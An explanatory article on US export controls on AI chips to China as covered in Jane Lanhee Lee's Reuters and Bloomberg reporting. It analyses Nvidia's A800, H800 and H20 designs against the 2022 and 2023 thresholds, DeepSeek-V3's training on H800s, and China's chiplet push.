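# Jane Lanhee Lee's reporting on US export controls on AI chips to China

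## The 2022 chip rules and Nvidia's A800

Jane Lanhee Lee is a technology reporter who has covered US limits on the sale of artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since 2022. She began on the computing beat for Reuters in the San Francisco Bay area. SEMI's *Jane Lee, Reuters*, a conference biography, credits her with 25 years of reporting from South Korea, China and the United States. She later moved to Bloomberg, and Fortune's *Jane Lanhee Lee* page carries her Bloomberg stories from 2025. Seven of her stories cover the chip controls, five for Reuters between 31 August 2022 and 13 July 2023, and two for Bloomberg, in late 2023 and on 21 May 2025.

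### Chips, links and licences

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. They suit AI because neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems, consist largely of multiplications and additions that can run at the same time.

Training, the stage at which a network learns from data, requires many chips for a large model because a single chip has too little memory and would take too long. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, fills 200 gigabytes, while the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, holds at most 80. Nvidia advertises that 2,048 A100s working together trained BERT, a language model that is small by current standards, in under a minute. A single A100 would need many hours.

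Engineers split the work across many chips, giving each a slice of the model or a share of the data, and the chips exchange intermediate results at every step. A chip sits idle while it waits for another chip's results. NVIDIA (2020) told customers that spreading work over several GPUs takes "extremely fast movement of data", and it promoted the A100's links of 600 gigabytes per second, which were fast enough for all the chips in a server to act as one very large GPU. Chip-to-chip speed became one of the two criteria the US used to decide which chips could be exported to China.

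An export licence is the government permission a company needs before it can ship a controlled product abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses.

### The order of August 2022

On 31 August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that US officials had told it to stop exporting two chips to China, the A100 and its faster successor, the H100, which Nvidia had announced that year. In *U.S. officials order Nvidia to halt sales of top AI chips*, Nellis and Lee (2022) called the move a major escalation that could cripple Chinese firms' ability to do advanced work such as image recognition. Officials told Nvidia they wanted to address the risk that a "military end use" or "military end user" in China would get the chips. The reporters explained that ordinary commercial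 products raise this concern because software that tags holiday photos can also search satellite pictures for weapons and bases, and software that answers a phone user's questions can also filter intercepted messages.

Nvidia told investors that it had booked $400 million in sales of the affected chips to China that quarter and could lose those sales if customers refused to buy other Nvidia products instead. Its shares fell 6.6 percent after hours. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, calculated that China was buying about a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre chips and called the hit "manageable". He was right about the financial effect, since Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, according to The Wire China (2025). China's share of the company's sales still fell from 21 percent to 13 percent because demand elsewhere grew faster.

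Nvidia's rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) had also received new licence requirements. It told Reuters that the requirements would stop exports of its MI250 AI chip to China, but that it believed the older MI100 would not be covered and expected no material effect on its business. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of attempting a "tech blockade", and its commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and harming global supply chains.

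Nvidia warned that the order might interfere with finishing the H100, because some of that work took place in China. About a day later, on 1 September, the government authorised the company to continue developing the chip there and to keep shipping orders through Hong Kong for a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). Nvidia still could not sell the A100 or H100 to Chinese customers without a licence.

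Legally, the "halt" was a licence requirement, and Nvidia planned to apply for exemptions. BIS had imposed it through what Lowenstein Sandler (2022), a law firm, identified as an "is informed" letter, a rarely used way to notify a single company that it needs a licence for particular goods. The Commerce Department would not tell Reuters what criteria it had applied, but Nvidia's securities filing gave a partial answer. *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, published by Shacknews, quotes the filing as saying that the requirement also covered Russia and applied to any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched or beat the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. The Reuters story left out these thresholds, which were important because Nvidia's engineers could use them to design a chip that didn't need a licence.

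Later reporting helps explain the timing of the letter. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, found that President Biden's staff had spent two years preparing the controls and that he had approved them by early 2022. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get any. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit, added urgency, though a former official denied that the controls were a direct response. Two weeks after the Reuters story, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors, a much broader aim than keeping particular chips away from the Chinese army.

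### The October test

The general rule came on 7 October 2022. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous military systems, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. The bureau also published the criteria that the Commerce Department had withheld in August.

A chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions together. Its total processing performance, or TPP, had to be at least 4,800, and its chip-to-chip speed had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second. (The name TPP came with a later rule; the 2022 text spells out the calculation without it.) The formula is short:

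TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Many chips can do twice as many operations per second if the numbers are half as long, so a count of operations would depend on which format the manufacturer chose to advertise. Multiplying by the bit length removes most of that difference. In the bureau's example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

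The exporter must use the highest value that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, ignoring "sparsity", a technique by which a chip skips over zeros and so appears to work faster. Nvidia's specifications for the A100 list 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 624 trillion with sparsity, so the exporter multiplies 312 by 16 to get 4,992. For the speed condition, the exporter adds up the traffic in both directions over all of the chip's connections to other chips, except those to ordinary working memory. The A100's total is 600.

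| | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chip-to-chip speed | Licence needed under this test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | | 4,800 | 600 GB/s | Only if a chip reaches both |
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |

The A100 exceeded the computing-power threshold by 4 percent and exactly met the threshold for link speed, so officials had evidently set the limits to cover a product already on the market. The rule applied only to chips that met both thresholds, so a designer could avoid it by falling below either one. Cutting the A100's computing power by about 4 percent, for example, would have exempted it without any change to its links.

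Fortune (2023) gave the usual explanation for including link speed, which is that chips with very fast links are the ones suited to networking in data centres and supercomputers. A gaming card may calculate quickly, but its owner doesn't need to join it to thousands of others. The second condition let officials target large training clusters and leave most consumer products alone, but it also exempted any powerful chip with slightly slower links.

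The rule came close to a ban on chips that met both conditions, since BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial". New provisions also extended the requirement to certain chips made outside the United States with American technology. This was essential because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Separate controls applied to goods for supercomputers in China and to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the US register of foreign bodies that need special permission to buy American technology. A chip below the thresholds could therefore be sold to an ordinary Chinese internet company, but not necessarily to every Chinese buyer.

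### How Lee found the A800

A month later, on 7 November 2022, Reuters published Lee's *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*. Her evidence came from public Chinese sales pages. At least two websites of major server makers were offering machines with an Nvidia chip called the A800, and one of those machines had earlier appeared in promotional material with the A100. A Chinese distributor, OmniSky, had posted specifications listing the A800's chip-to-chip speed as 400 gigabytes per second, compared with the A100's 600. Lee compared the A800's speed with the new rule's threshold, which made it clear that the chip was meant to comply with the export controls.

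Nvidia confirmed it the same day. A spokesperson told Lee that the A800 was an alternative to the A100 for customers in China, had gone into production in the third quarter, and met the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed it". The rule covers chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden speed, so a software limit that a buyer could remove would not have exempted the chip.

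The A800 went into production in Nvidia's financial third quarter, which ended in October. The rule came out on October 7, so Nvidia would have had very little time to design, test and manufacture even a modified chip in response to it. Nvidia probably worked from the August letter instead, which had two thresholds set near the A100's level. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates the modification to October 2022, but Nvidia's statement to Lee and its August filing suggest an earlier start.

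Lee showed the specifications to Wayne Lam, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight. He thought the A800 looked like "a repackaged A100 GPU" designed to avoid the restrictions, and that it made good business sense given the size of the Chinese market. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a server manufacturer's product guide, supports his description of the hardware. It lists the speed of the links as the "only difference" between the two chips and gives the A800 the same 312 trillion operations per second as the A100.

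Lam also judged the slower links a clear downgrade for a data centre that uses thousands of chips together. That is true, but the size of the penalty is hard to tell from the specification because it depends on how long chips wait for data. Data that takes two seconds to cross the A100's links takes three on the A800's. The whole job takes about 5 percent longer if chips spend a tenth of their time waiting for such transfers, and 25 percent longer if they spend half. The slowed links, which Nvidia calls NVLink, connect chips inside one server. The change did not affect the equipment that carries traffic between servers. A customer with good engineers could arrange the work so that the slow links mattered less.

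Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the A800, and the department declined to comment, so readers could not tell whether officials had knowingly accepted such a chip or had overlooked the possibility. The server makers Inspur and H3C did not respond, nor did OmniSky, so the story contains no sales figures and no account from a customer. Lee did establish that an American company had a near-copy of a banned chip on sale in China within weeks of the rule, by her account the first reported case of its kind. Nvidia later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, and the government restricted exports of both chips to China in October 2023.

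### Why governments reach for chips

The controls are an early, large-scale case of compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring access to the computing power ("compute") it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the general case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people that advanced AI also depends on.

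- **Detectability.** Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large data centres, some drawing as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes, and facilities of that size are hard to hide.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and compare them by measurable specifications such as operations per second and chip-to-chip speed.
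- **Concentrated supply.** One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes, and Nvidia designs over 90 percent of data-centre GPUs.

The events of 2022 fit this description. Because supply was so concentrated, BIS could reach most of the market with a letter to Nvidia and new requirements for AMD. But the precise numerical thresholds helped both BIS and Nvidia. Exporters could apply them using a chip's brochure, and Nvidia immediately designed a chip to fall just below them.

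Sastry and colleagues cite the October rule as proof that compute governance already exists, without calling it wise or effective. They warn that denying chips to a whole country also blocks harmless uses, raises political tension and gives that country more reason to build its own. They discuss an alternative in which chips in an approved group would exchange data at full speed, but any connection outside the group would be drastically slower. Small jobs would then run normally, while very large clusters would be inefficient. They describe such mechanisms as unproven. The A800's limit was much cruder, because its links to other chips were slower whatever the buyer was doing. The October test applied to each chip separately, regardless of how many a buyer put together.

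## The H800 and how far it slowed Chinese AI in 2023

On 21 March 2023, four months after Lee's story about the A800, Nvidia confirmed that it had altered its newest chip, the H100, in the same way to make the H800, which it could legally export to China. Nellis and Lee also reported that the cloud computing units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800. Cloud companies rent out their machines, so chips sold to these three could reach much of the Chinese AI industry. The next morning in Asia, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that young start-ups building language models, the programs behind chatbots, could look forward to "excellent cloud capabilities" from the three firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

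Nvidia would not explain how the H800 differed from the H100. A chip industry source in China told Nellis and Lee that Nvidia had mainly reduced the speed of data transfer between chips, to about half the H100's. Later documents support this but also show a second cut. Nvidia sold both chips in two forms, a card for a standard slot and a module for a purpose-built server, and the H100's chip-to-chip links were faster in the module. A seller's data sheet, *SKY-TESL-H100-80P SKY-TESL-H800-80P* (2023), compares the cards. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives the link speeds for the modules.

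| | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-to-chip speed, module | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Chip-to-chip speed, card | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Peak 32-bit operations per second, card | 48 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Peak 64-bit operations per second, card | 51 trillion | 0.8 trillion |
| Memory, card | 80 GB | 80 GB |

The source did not mention the steep drop in 64-bit performance. Scientists use 64-bit numbers in simulations where small rounding errors build up, but AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so the cloud companies had little reason to care.

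The three companies can't have been using many H800s in March. Six weeks later, Reuters reported that Nvidia had not started shipping the chip in high volumes. Tencent Cloud released the beta version of its H800 service in August 2023, according to its release notes.

### "Only minimal effects"

On 3 May Reuters published *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules*, which Lee wrote with Nellis and Josh Ye, a Reuters reporter in Hong Kong. They concluded that the controls were having "only minimal effects" on China's tech sector. They had seen a specification sheet that gave the H800's chip-to-chip speed as 400 gigabytes per second, against 900 for the H100. Industry experts told them that the H800 would probably take 10 to 30 percent longer on some AI tasks and could double some costs.

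Naveen Rao, the source of the 10 to 30 percent figure, ran MosaicML, a start-up that helped AI models run better on limited hardware. He thought engineers could get around the slower links "algorithmically", and did not expect them to be a real barrier for something like ten years. An anonymous industry source gave the example of a $10 million training run, which would cost $20 million on a chip that took twice as long. That would be unpleasant but well within the means of Alibaba or Baidu. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research in Shanghai, had heard from AI companies that the handicap was "relatively small and manageable".

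Cade Daniel, a software engineer at the start-up Anyscale, thought the damage was limited for a different reason. He thought the restriction would have hurt much more if the industry still expected models to keep getting bigger, as it had two years earlier. Researchers were now trying to make their models smaller, and smaller models need fewer chips and less data transfer between them.

Nvidia, however, told Reuters that the rules forced it to make products with "an expanding gap between the two markets". Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, expected the gap to "grow quickly over time" because training requirements were doubling every six to 12 months.

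Several of these people had a commercial interest in their answers. Rao's company sold ways of doing more with weaker hardware, and Nvidia had good reason to persuade Washington that the existing rules were strict enough. They may still have been right, but nobody in the story had measured an H800 against an H100 on a real training job. Few H800s had been delivered, so the claim of "minimal effects" was largely a forecast, though the reporters put it in the present tense.

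Officials may also have wanted the early effects to be small. A chip executive who knew of private discussions with regulators told Reuters that the export limit had to avoid immediate disruption and still "over time degrade China's capability". The reporters added that Washington feared a shock would make Chinese buyers abandon American chips and put more effort into their own. The same tension appeared publicly in a briefing published as *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022). Kendler, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration, repeated National Security Advisor Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead but also promised "the least possible impact on commercial activity".

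### What a 10 to 30 percent slowdown implies

Rao's reasoning does not appear in the story, but it's easy to work out what his estimate requires. Suppose that a training job takes one unit of time on H100s, and that for a share c of that time the chips wait for data from one another with nothing to compute. The remaining 1 − c is computing, which the H800 does just as fast. Data that crosses the H100's links in one second needs 900 ÷ 400 = 2.25 seconds on the H800's, so the new total is:

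(1 − c) + 2.25c = 1 + 1.25c

A 10 percent slowdown therefore means that c is 8 percent, and a 30 percent slowdown means that c is 24 percent. For the job to take twice as long, as in the $20 million example, the H100s would have to spend 80 percent of their time waiting. Engineers would redesign such a job before running it. The example is a reasonable argument that rich companies could absorb even a very bad outcome, but a poor estimate of what the H800 would cost them.

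Waiting for data was a substantial problem even on unrestricted chips. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) compared A100 and H100 clusters and found that training used 59.67 percent of the A100s' theoretical computing power but only 40.77 percent of the H100s'. It attributed the drop to a 12.83 percent increase in communication that did not overlap with computing, because the H100 computed more than three times as fast as the A100 but had links only 50 percent faster. The H800 had the H100's computing speed but slower links than the A100, so its links carried less than a quarter as much data per unit of computing power as the A100's.

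The formula will overstate the damage if c includes waiting for traffic between servers, which Nvidia did not slow, and understate it if the longer transfers outlast the computing they overlap with. For example, a transfer that takes four seconds on the H100 adds no time if the chip has six seconds of other work to do meanwhile. On the H800 the same transfer takes nine seconds, so the step takes nine seconds instead of six, although c was zero. This could matter a good deal, since *MAD Max Beyond Single-Node* (2023), a study of training across a large fleet of machines, found that more than 65 percent of communication calls in language-model training overlapped with computing. Rao's range is plausible for a well-tuned job, but a badly tuned one could do worse.

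Engineers found ways to recover some of the loss. *FlexLink* (Shen, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) describes software written at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Standard software sends traffic inside a server over NVLink and leaves the other connections largely idle. Ant Group's software moved 2 to 22 percent of the traffic onto those other connections, and common exchanges among eight H800s ran up to 27 percent faster. If every transfer gained that much, the penalty would fall from 1.25c to about 0.77c, and a 30 percent slowdown would shrink to less than 19 percent.

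Dally's prediction follows from the same arithmetic. The rule held the H800's links below a fixed speed, while Nvidia could keep improving the chips it sold elsewhere. Its later GB200 system has links of 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 1,800 counting both directions, as the rule does. The H800's links run at 400, so moving the same data takes 4.5 times as long. A job that spent 8 to 24 percent of its time waiting for data on the GB200 would take 28 to 84 percent longer with the H800's links. This estimate excludes any gain in the newer chips' computing speed.

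Tencent's figures can't show how far the H800 slowed Chinese AI, because they compare the chip with the company's own older equipment. Reuters reported Tencent's estimate that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest AI model from 11 days to four. Pandaily's *Tencent Cloud Launches New High-Performance Computing Cluster* (2023) reports that Tencent had already cut the time from 50 days to 11 with its earlier technology and projected four days for the new cluster. Jiemian's *Tencent launches new HCC* adds that the comparison used the same dataset and that the new cluster performed three times as well as the previous generation.

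The reporters used the estimate fairly, as evidence that even a slowed chip was an improvement for Chinese firms. To measure how much the controls slowed its training, Tencent would have had to compare its cluster with an equal number of H100s. If Rao was right, those H100s would have finished the job in 3.1 to 3.6 days, so the restriction would have delayed Tencent by less than a day.

### The ceiling on "extremely precise numbers"

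The May story got an important part of the rules wrong. It described one limit on a chip's ability to calculate "extremely precise numbers", aimed at military supercomputers, and a separate limit on chip-to-chip speed, which affects AI. The October 2022 chip test uses a chip's best score at any bit length, so it has no specific limit on high-precision calculation. It also covers a chip only if the chip meets both the performance and chip-to-chip speed thresholds, as Nellis and Lee had reported in March.

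The 64-bit limit comes from another provision, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for chips that an exporter knew would go into a "supercomputer" in China. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. This limit applies to a whole installation, and any single chip falls far below it.

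The supercomputer provision probably explains why Nvidia cut the H800's 64-bit performance. About 1,960 H100 cards in one hall reach the 64-bit limit of 100 petaflops, while it would take 125,000 H800s. The H800 reaches the 32-bit limit first, at about 4,170 cards, so the cut let a Chinese customer put roughly twice as many cards in one place before the provision applied. Zhao and colleagues attribute the reduction to "regulatory compliance" without naming a rule.

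The reporters' industry sources were therefore describing a real change, and they had grounds for calling the measure effective against scientific supercomputers, since the H800 card's peak speed in 64-bit calculations was less than 2 percent of the H100's. The H800's computing power for AI was more than three times the rules' TPP threshold, and the chip was legal to export only because its links to other chips were slow. But anyone relying on the story would have concluded that the rules set no limit on a chip's computing power for AI.

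### DeepSeek-V3

A better test of the forecasts came in December 2024, when DeepSeek published the language model DeepSeek-V3. The company had trained it on 2,048 H800s in 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or about 57 days for the whole cluster. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that much computing would cost $5.6 million.

This figure covers only the final training run, though it became famous as the cost of the model. It leaves out salaries, earlier research and the experiments the team used to choose its methods and data. Zhao and colleagues describe some of that work, including trials of 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The figure also doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on buying and housing its chips.

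Some people also doubted the number of GPU-hours DeepSeek claimed. The scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), which estimate the computation needed from the size of a model and its training data, give about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close enough to DeepSeek's figure to make it credible.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 took on the weaker H800. Most of the difference comes from the design of the model. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many specialised parts, of which only a few work on each token (a word or piece of a word). It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, while Llama uses all 405 billion. By Zhao and colleagues' count, training takes 250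 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, nearly ten times as many. A company with H100s could have used the same design and reduced its GPU-hours just as much, so the comparison doesn't show how much the H800's slower links slowed training.

The engineers did have to plan around those links. A common way to train a large model is to split each layer's calculations among several chips, which must then combine their results before the next layer can start. Zhao and colleagues avoided this method in training because it was inefficient on the H800. They arranged the work so that chips computed on one batch of data while exchanging another, and sent data to the model's experts as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which halved its volume.

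The team also changed how the model chose its experts. Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, which were spread across eight servers, 32 on each. The time needed to send a token between servers grows in proportion to the number of servers it must reach, so the team halved the maximum by limiting every token to four servers. Links inside each server then passed the token to the right chips. Nvidia had slowed these links to satisfy the rule, but they were still about four times as fast as each chip's connection to the outside network, so the network was the bottleneck for this traffic.

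During training, the workarounds used up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, about 15 percent, for communication instead of computing. An H100 cluster would also need some units for communication, so the export rules account for only part of the lost computing capacity.

Rao was right that engineers could get around the slower links with better algorithms. His ten-year forecast was never properly tested, because the US barred the H800 in October 2023. Daniel was half right. DeepSeek-V3 needs much less computing per token than Llama, but it has more parameters in total. Large-scale training also continued, and Zhao and colleagues list companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, that have built clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips.

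The DeepSeek paper also lends some support to Dally's point about a growing gap. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast a model like theirs could produce text if communication were the only limit. They assumed that each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and exchanges about six megabytes with the experts in each layer. That exchange takes 121 microseconds over a network connection of 50 gigabytes per second and 6.7 microseconds over the GB200's links. Across the model's 61 layers, this limits output to 67 tokens per second on the slower system and about 1,200 on the GB200. The team did not test these theoretical limits, and an H100 cluster with the same network connections would also face the lower one. The figures illustrate how far Nvidia's newest systems had moved ahead of both the H800 and the H100.

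### A weak threshold

DeepSeek-V3 is strong evidence that the 2022 threshold was too loose. The rule allowed Nvidia to sell China chips with the H100's full computing power for AI as long as their links to other chips were slow, and a skilled team used about 2,000 of these chips to train a model close to the best in the world. US officials had reached a similar judgement long before the model appeared. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) told clients that the October 2023 rules covered the A800 and H800, which had been "just outside the scope" of the earlier ones.

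The DeepSeek case is much weaker evidence against chip controls in general, because DeepSeek used a chip that the controls had let through. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* goes too far in concluding from this case that "even the most effective hardware controls" cannot completely halt progress. That may well be true, since better algorithms help on any hardware, but a model trained on H800s can't show it. The relevant test would be a model trained only with the types and numbers of chips that a stricter rule allowed.

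The number of chips seems to have constrained DeepSeek more than the speed of the links between them. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but because of "policy and regulatory constraints" they connected just over two thousand, the number they used to train the model. DeepSeek's chief executive said money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

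## The October 2023 rules and China's turn to chip packaging

The H800 gave Chinese companies a strong chip but left them dependent on Nvidia. Making a rival chip in China was difficult because the October 2022 rules also restricted exports of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. On 13 July 2023, Reuters published *Chip wars*, a long investigation of one possible way around this. Lee and Baptista (2023) reported that "chiplets" had become a central part of China's plan for self-reliance in semiconductors.

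A chiplet is a small chip designed to be packaged with others so that they work as one larger chip. Advanced packaging refers to the methods of joining chiplets closely together. Apple, Intel and AMD already sold products built this way.

### Why chiplets appealed to China

Chiplets help a manufacturer with limited equipment because a defect ruins less silicon when the chips are small. *All In*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, illustrates the problem with the A100, which is so big that only 66 fit on a standard silicon wafer. If 20 random defects each spoil one chip, 46 good ones remain. If each A100 is instead split into four chiplets, the wafer holds 264, and the same 20 defects leave 244, enough for 61 complete sets. With 40 defects, the wafer yields 26 whole chips or 56 sets. These figures ignore the extra area that chiplets need for their connections and any losses in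 packaging. Chinese factories stood to gain more than most, since their older machines had to print fine patterns in several passes, with a chance of error in each.

Packaging chiplets together does not improve their transistors. To do the same work, a package of chiplets made with an older process still needs more silicon and more power than a chip made with the newest one.

Lee and Baptista based their account of a national push on hundreds of US and Chinese patents and dozens of procurement documents, research papers, grants and policy papers. Chinese officials had barely mentioned chiplets before 2021, but the reporters counted at least 20 policy documents that mentioned them afterwards. In six tenders, state-run and military-linked laboratories sought chips made with domestic chiplet technology. Huawei, the telecoms and chip-design company, published over 900 chiplet patent applications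 and grants in China in 2022, up from 30 in 2017. Companies using the technology had announced more than a dozen new or expanded factories, worth over 40 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion).

Most of this is evidence of intent and money, and a company can file hundreds of patents without being able to make the product in volume. The customs data are firmer evidence, though they cover equipment for every kind of packaging. China's purchases of packaging equipment reached $3.3 billion in 2021, up from a previous high of $1.7 billion in 2018, then fell to $2.3 billion in 2022 as the chip market declined.

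The story opened with zGlue, a struggling Silicon Valley start-up that sold its patents in 2021. Thirteen months later, its technology appeared in the portfolio of Chipuller, a start-up in Shenzhen. Chipuller acquired 28 patents in all through a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. Chipuller's chairman, Yang Meng, said zGlue's lawyer had consulted the Commerce Department and CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. A Chipuller spokesperson acknowledged that neither Chipuller nor the possibility of a Chinese owner came up in those discussions. Lawyers told the reporters that a sale of patents alone would not necessarily give CFIUS authority over the deal. Representative Mike Gallagher, an influential critic of China in Congress, called for reform.

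The sale is weaker evidence of a loss of American technology than it appears, because patents are public and the sale transferred legal rights to inventions that anyone could already read about. Yang had also invested in zGlue in 2015 and later became its chairman, so the buyer was already familiar with the technology.

Yang told Reuters that China and the United States were "on the same starting line" in chiplets, unlike in other chip technologies. He had a company to promote, but he also cautioned that the advanced part of China's packaging industry was "not very big". Charles Shi, an analyst at the brokerage Needham, called chiplets China's "grand strategy" for working around the limits on equipment and added, "I think it might even work."

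### The October 2023 test

Three months later the US rewrote its chip test. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. In the revision, which it released on 17 October 2023, it dropped chip-to-chip speed, the condition that the A800 and H800 were designed to avoid. It kept TPP and added a second measure:

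performance density = TPP ÷ area of the die in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the two measures produce these tiers:

| To ship to China, the exporter needs | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| A licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| A licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| To notify BIS first | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
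| To notify BIS first | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |
| Neither | Anything else | Anything else |

BIS kept its presumption of denial for licence applications for top-tier chips. For lower-tier chips, an exporter had to notify the bureau before the first shipment, and officials then had 25 days to decide whether to allow the sale without a licence. Consumer chips were exempt from the test if their TPP was below 4,800 and otherwise needed only a notification.

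Lee has no known story on the revision itself. Bloomberg's 17 October report, as republished by Stars and Stripes, credits only Benjamin Purvis, for assistance. A senior official said in the report that the lower tier was meant to let the government watch sales of slightly inferior chips, which a buyer with plenty of money and some improvisation could still use for AI.

The test gives a clear answer for each of Nvidia's three main China chips.

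| | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence |
| H800 | About 990 trillion | About 15,800 | About 19 | Licence |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | About 2.9 | Neither |

The A800 has the same computing power as the A100, so it exceeds the TPP limit regardless of its link speed. It also exceeds the density limit of 5.92, which is 2 percent below the A100's 6.04. Officials had again set a limit just below the level of a chip already on the market. The H800 far exceeds both limits. The H20, which Nvidia designed after the revision, is 1.3 percent below the TPP at which the lower tier begins.

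### Small chips and padded chips

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to escape by dividing a chip up. If Nvidia cut the A100's design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a customer could buy three times as many. But each would have a third of the area, so its density would still be 6.04 and it would still need a licence. The density limit also keeps foreign firms from selling China most kinds of powerful chiplet for assembly into something larger.

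BIS slightly overstated the effect of the density limit when it wrote that the limit "prevents the workaround" of buying many smaller chips. If Nvidia divided the A100 into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of 1,248, below the 1,600 at which density begins to count, and would need neither a licence nor a notification. This workaround would be unattractive because the customer would have to connect four times as many chips, which would mean more waiting for data.

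A designer could also try to lower a chip's density by making it bigger. The rule counts only the area of logic dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors, so adding cheap silicon from an older process doesn't lower the density. Idle space on a modern die does count, but it's expensive. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need almost 3,000 square millimetres of modern silicon to stay out of the notification tier, more than three and a half times the area of an A100, which has slightly more computing power.

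*Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis on 24 October, predicted that these limits left Nvidia with "no way to really game these rules" and would force it back to the level of the V100, its leading chip of 2017. Sixteen days later, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2.

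### The H20

Nvidia got the H20 through the test largely by leaving silicon unused. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes the H20 as a downgraded chip of the H100's generation, designed to comply with the export rules. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* that the H20 has 41 percent fewer cores than the top version of the H100. Its TPP is 85 percent lower, so Nvidia must also have slowed the arithmetic inside each core.

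The H20 needed a large die to pass the density limit. At its TPP, the die must be larger than 740 square millimetres for the density to fall below 3.2. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, and if the H20 uses the same one, its density is 2.9. Patel and colleagues had written in October that blank silicon would not help Nvidia because the regulation accounted for it. However, the rule counts the whole area of a modern logic die, whether or not all of its circuits work.

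Their prediction about raw computing power was nearly right, since the V100 performed about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the H20 performs 148 trillion, but they misjudged how useful such a chip could be. In November they reported that one of the new chips, which their headline identifies as the H20, was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, the work of running a finished language model. To produce each new word, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. The 2023 test did not limit memory speed and no longer limited chip-to-chip speed, so Nvidia could keep both high. The H20 was much weaker for training, which depends more on computing power.

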